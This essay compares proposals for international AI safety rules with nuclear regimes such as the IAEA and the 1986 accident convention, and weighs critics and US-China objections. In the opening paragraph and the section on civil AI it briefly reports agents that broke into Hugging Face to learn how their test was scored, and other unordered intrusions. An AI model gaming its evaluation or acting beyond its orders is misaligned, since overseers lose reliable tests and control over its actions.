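Seokki Cha's 2024 article *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* goes well beyond warnings and takes the IAEA's nuclear safety rules as its model. Cha argues for common international standards that narrow the differences between national rules and that specialists keep revising as risks change. He is especially concerned with the intermediate goals that an AI system sets for itself while carrying out a task, which may conflict with what its users want. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to find out how their test was scored were pursuing such a goal.

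Cha's proposal borrows the IAEA's consent-based approach. Governments could adopt voluntary AI standards without inspectors, as Hungary adopted the Agency's reactor codes. But reactor specialists in the 1970s already agreed on much of what a safe plant needed, such as backup power for the pumps. AI researchers do not yet have an equivalent list for keeping a model's intermediate goals in line with its users' wishes.

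Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and their co-writers make a more ambitious proposal, for a system centred on the United Nations. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), which a programme led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh reissued online in November 2026, looks for lessons in nuclear safety, climate science, trade and public health. It praises the IAEA for combining "rigorous inspections" with technical assistance, and for balancing "enforceability and collaboration".

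The paper conflates nuclear safeguards with nuclear safety. Its footnotes cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the inspections, and the Early Notification Convention as an example of "authoritative regulatory systems". But those inspections are safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons, and nobody enforces the notification convention, so the enforceable safety regime that the paper recommends as a precedent does not exist. A government that joined an "IAEA for AI" on this description might not know whether it was agreeing to inspections or to a safety convention that nobody enforces.

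Critics of the nuclear comparison make a similar mistake in the other direction. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American specialists in military technology, give three reasons for rejecting it. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It also has no input like plutonium or enriched uranium that a few suppliers can deny to everyone else. Even advanced chips, a market dominated by one Taiwanese company, are smuggled into China. Finally, nuclear weapons changed a state's position as soon as it had one, whereas AI gives an advantage that grows gradually. They conclude that work on an IAEA for AI takes time from better solutions.

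Afina and Lewis (2023), of the London think tank Chatham House, had argued much the same earlier in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*. They stressed that inspectors can find tiny traces of nuclear material and so expose secret work, while software leaves no comparable traces. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. That is still mostly true, but AI accidents that cross borders have now happened.

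These are strong arguments against copying safeguards, but they are much weaker against copying the accident treaties, which never depended on controlling uranium. Sweden could want Moscow to notify it of an accident without restricting anyone's access to nuclear material. The same critics recommend bodies that resemble the IAEA's safety side quite closely. Horowitz and Kahn suggest the International Civil Aviation Organization, which writes common safety standards, and Afina and Lewis suggest a scientific panel like the one on climate change and the United Nations telecommunications agency.

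Their point about generality does apply to accident treaties, though. The drafters of the 1986 convention could list the facilities it covered in a few lines, whereas a list of the places where people use AI would include most offices.

### Where civil AI ends

The 1986 convention excludes nuclear weapons, which are easy to distinguish from power stations. By contrast, the same language model may answer customers' questions for a bank and summarise intelligence for an army. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. But Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is not a weapon, and expect most military uses to be tasks such as decision support, for which an army can use much the same software as a company. Excluding every model that an army uses would therefore exclude most of the leading ones, but generals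 would object if governments excluded nothing.

Ownership does not clearly separate military from civilian AI. Governments developed nuclear weapons and keep them under tight control, but McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that private companies lead in AI and that the US military now relies on civilian innovation. He thinks governments could begin with narrow military questions such as autonomous weapons and targeted killing, although he judged even that unlikely at the time.

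Governments could draw the line by use instead. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind the aviation body that Horowitz and Kahn recommend, applies only to civil aircraft. It counts any aircraft in military, customs or police service as a state aircraft, so the same type of plane can fall on either side. This has worked reasonably well for eighty years, but a military flight can usually be identified by its crew, markings and base. An army's request to a model looks like any other from the outside. The developer may be able to tell the difference on its own servers, but not when somebody runs a downloaded copy.

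Another option is to cover any event in which an agent did something nobody had ordered. This fits the break-ins of 2026 well and avoids the question of who was using the model. But if Washington reported every unordered intrusion, Beijing could infer that any intrusion Washington did not report was deliberate. Intelligence agencies would dislike that, and they might be tempted to report a spying operation as an accident. To check, the country that received the report would have to ask for the agent's logs, which would show how the agent worked.

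The line drawn around reactors in 1986 was imperfect too, since Russia claimed in 2019 that a missile's reactor fell outside the convention. Such disputes were exceptions, but almost any serious AI incident could start one, so a workable agreement would probably have to be much narrower than "AI safety". Melanie Sisson of Brookings, for example, would have both countries promise that only a human may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure.

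### Objections to slowing down

Neither government has accepted an agreement that would delay its own developers. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful". He has also warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. Some members of Congress disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called in November for a pause in the development of advanced AI.

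China objects mainly to restraints that other countries design. Its officials argue that safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and they see many American export controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China would continue the AI dialogue with the United States but wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. This leaves no organisation that both governments would accept as the host of a treaty, whereas both superpowers accepted the IAEA in 1986. Beijing may be more willing to restrain its own companies. Lee and Hedlin report that it has sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. The Chinese developer Z.ai and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI are also drafting a scheme that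 would classify open models as green, yellow or red, and red models would not be published until a review was complete.

A duty to warn avoids most of these objections, because a developer can report an accident without delaying its next model. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, proposed a harder subject for the next round, which is what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, but an exchange would not require anyone to run the tests. A rule requiring them would delay both countries' companies, and each government would want proof that the other's companies were being delayed as much as its own.
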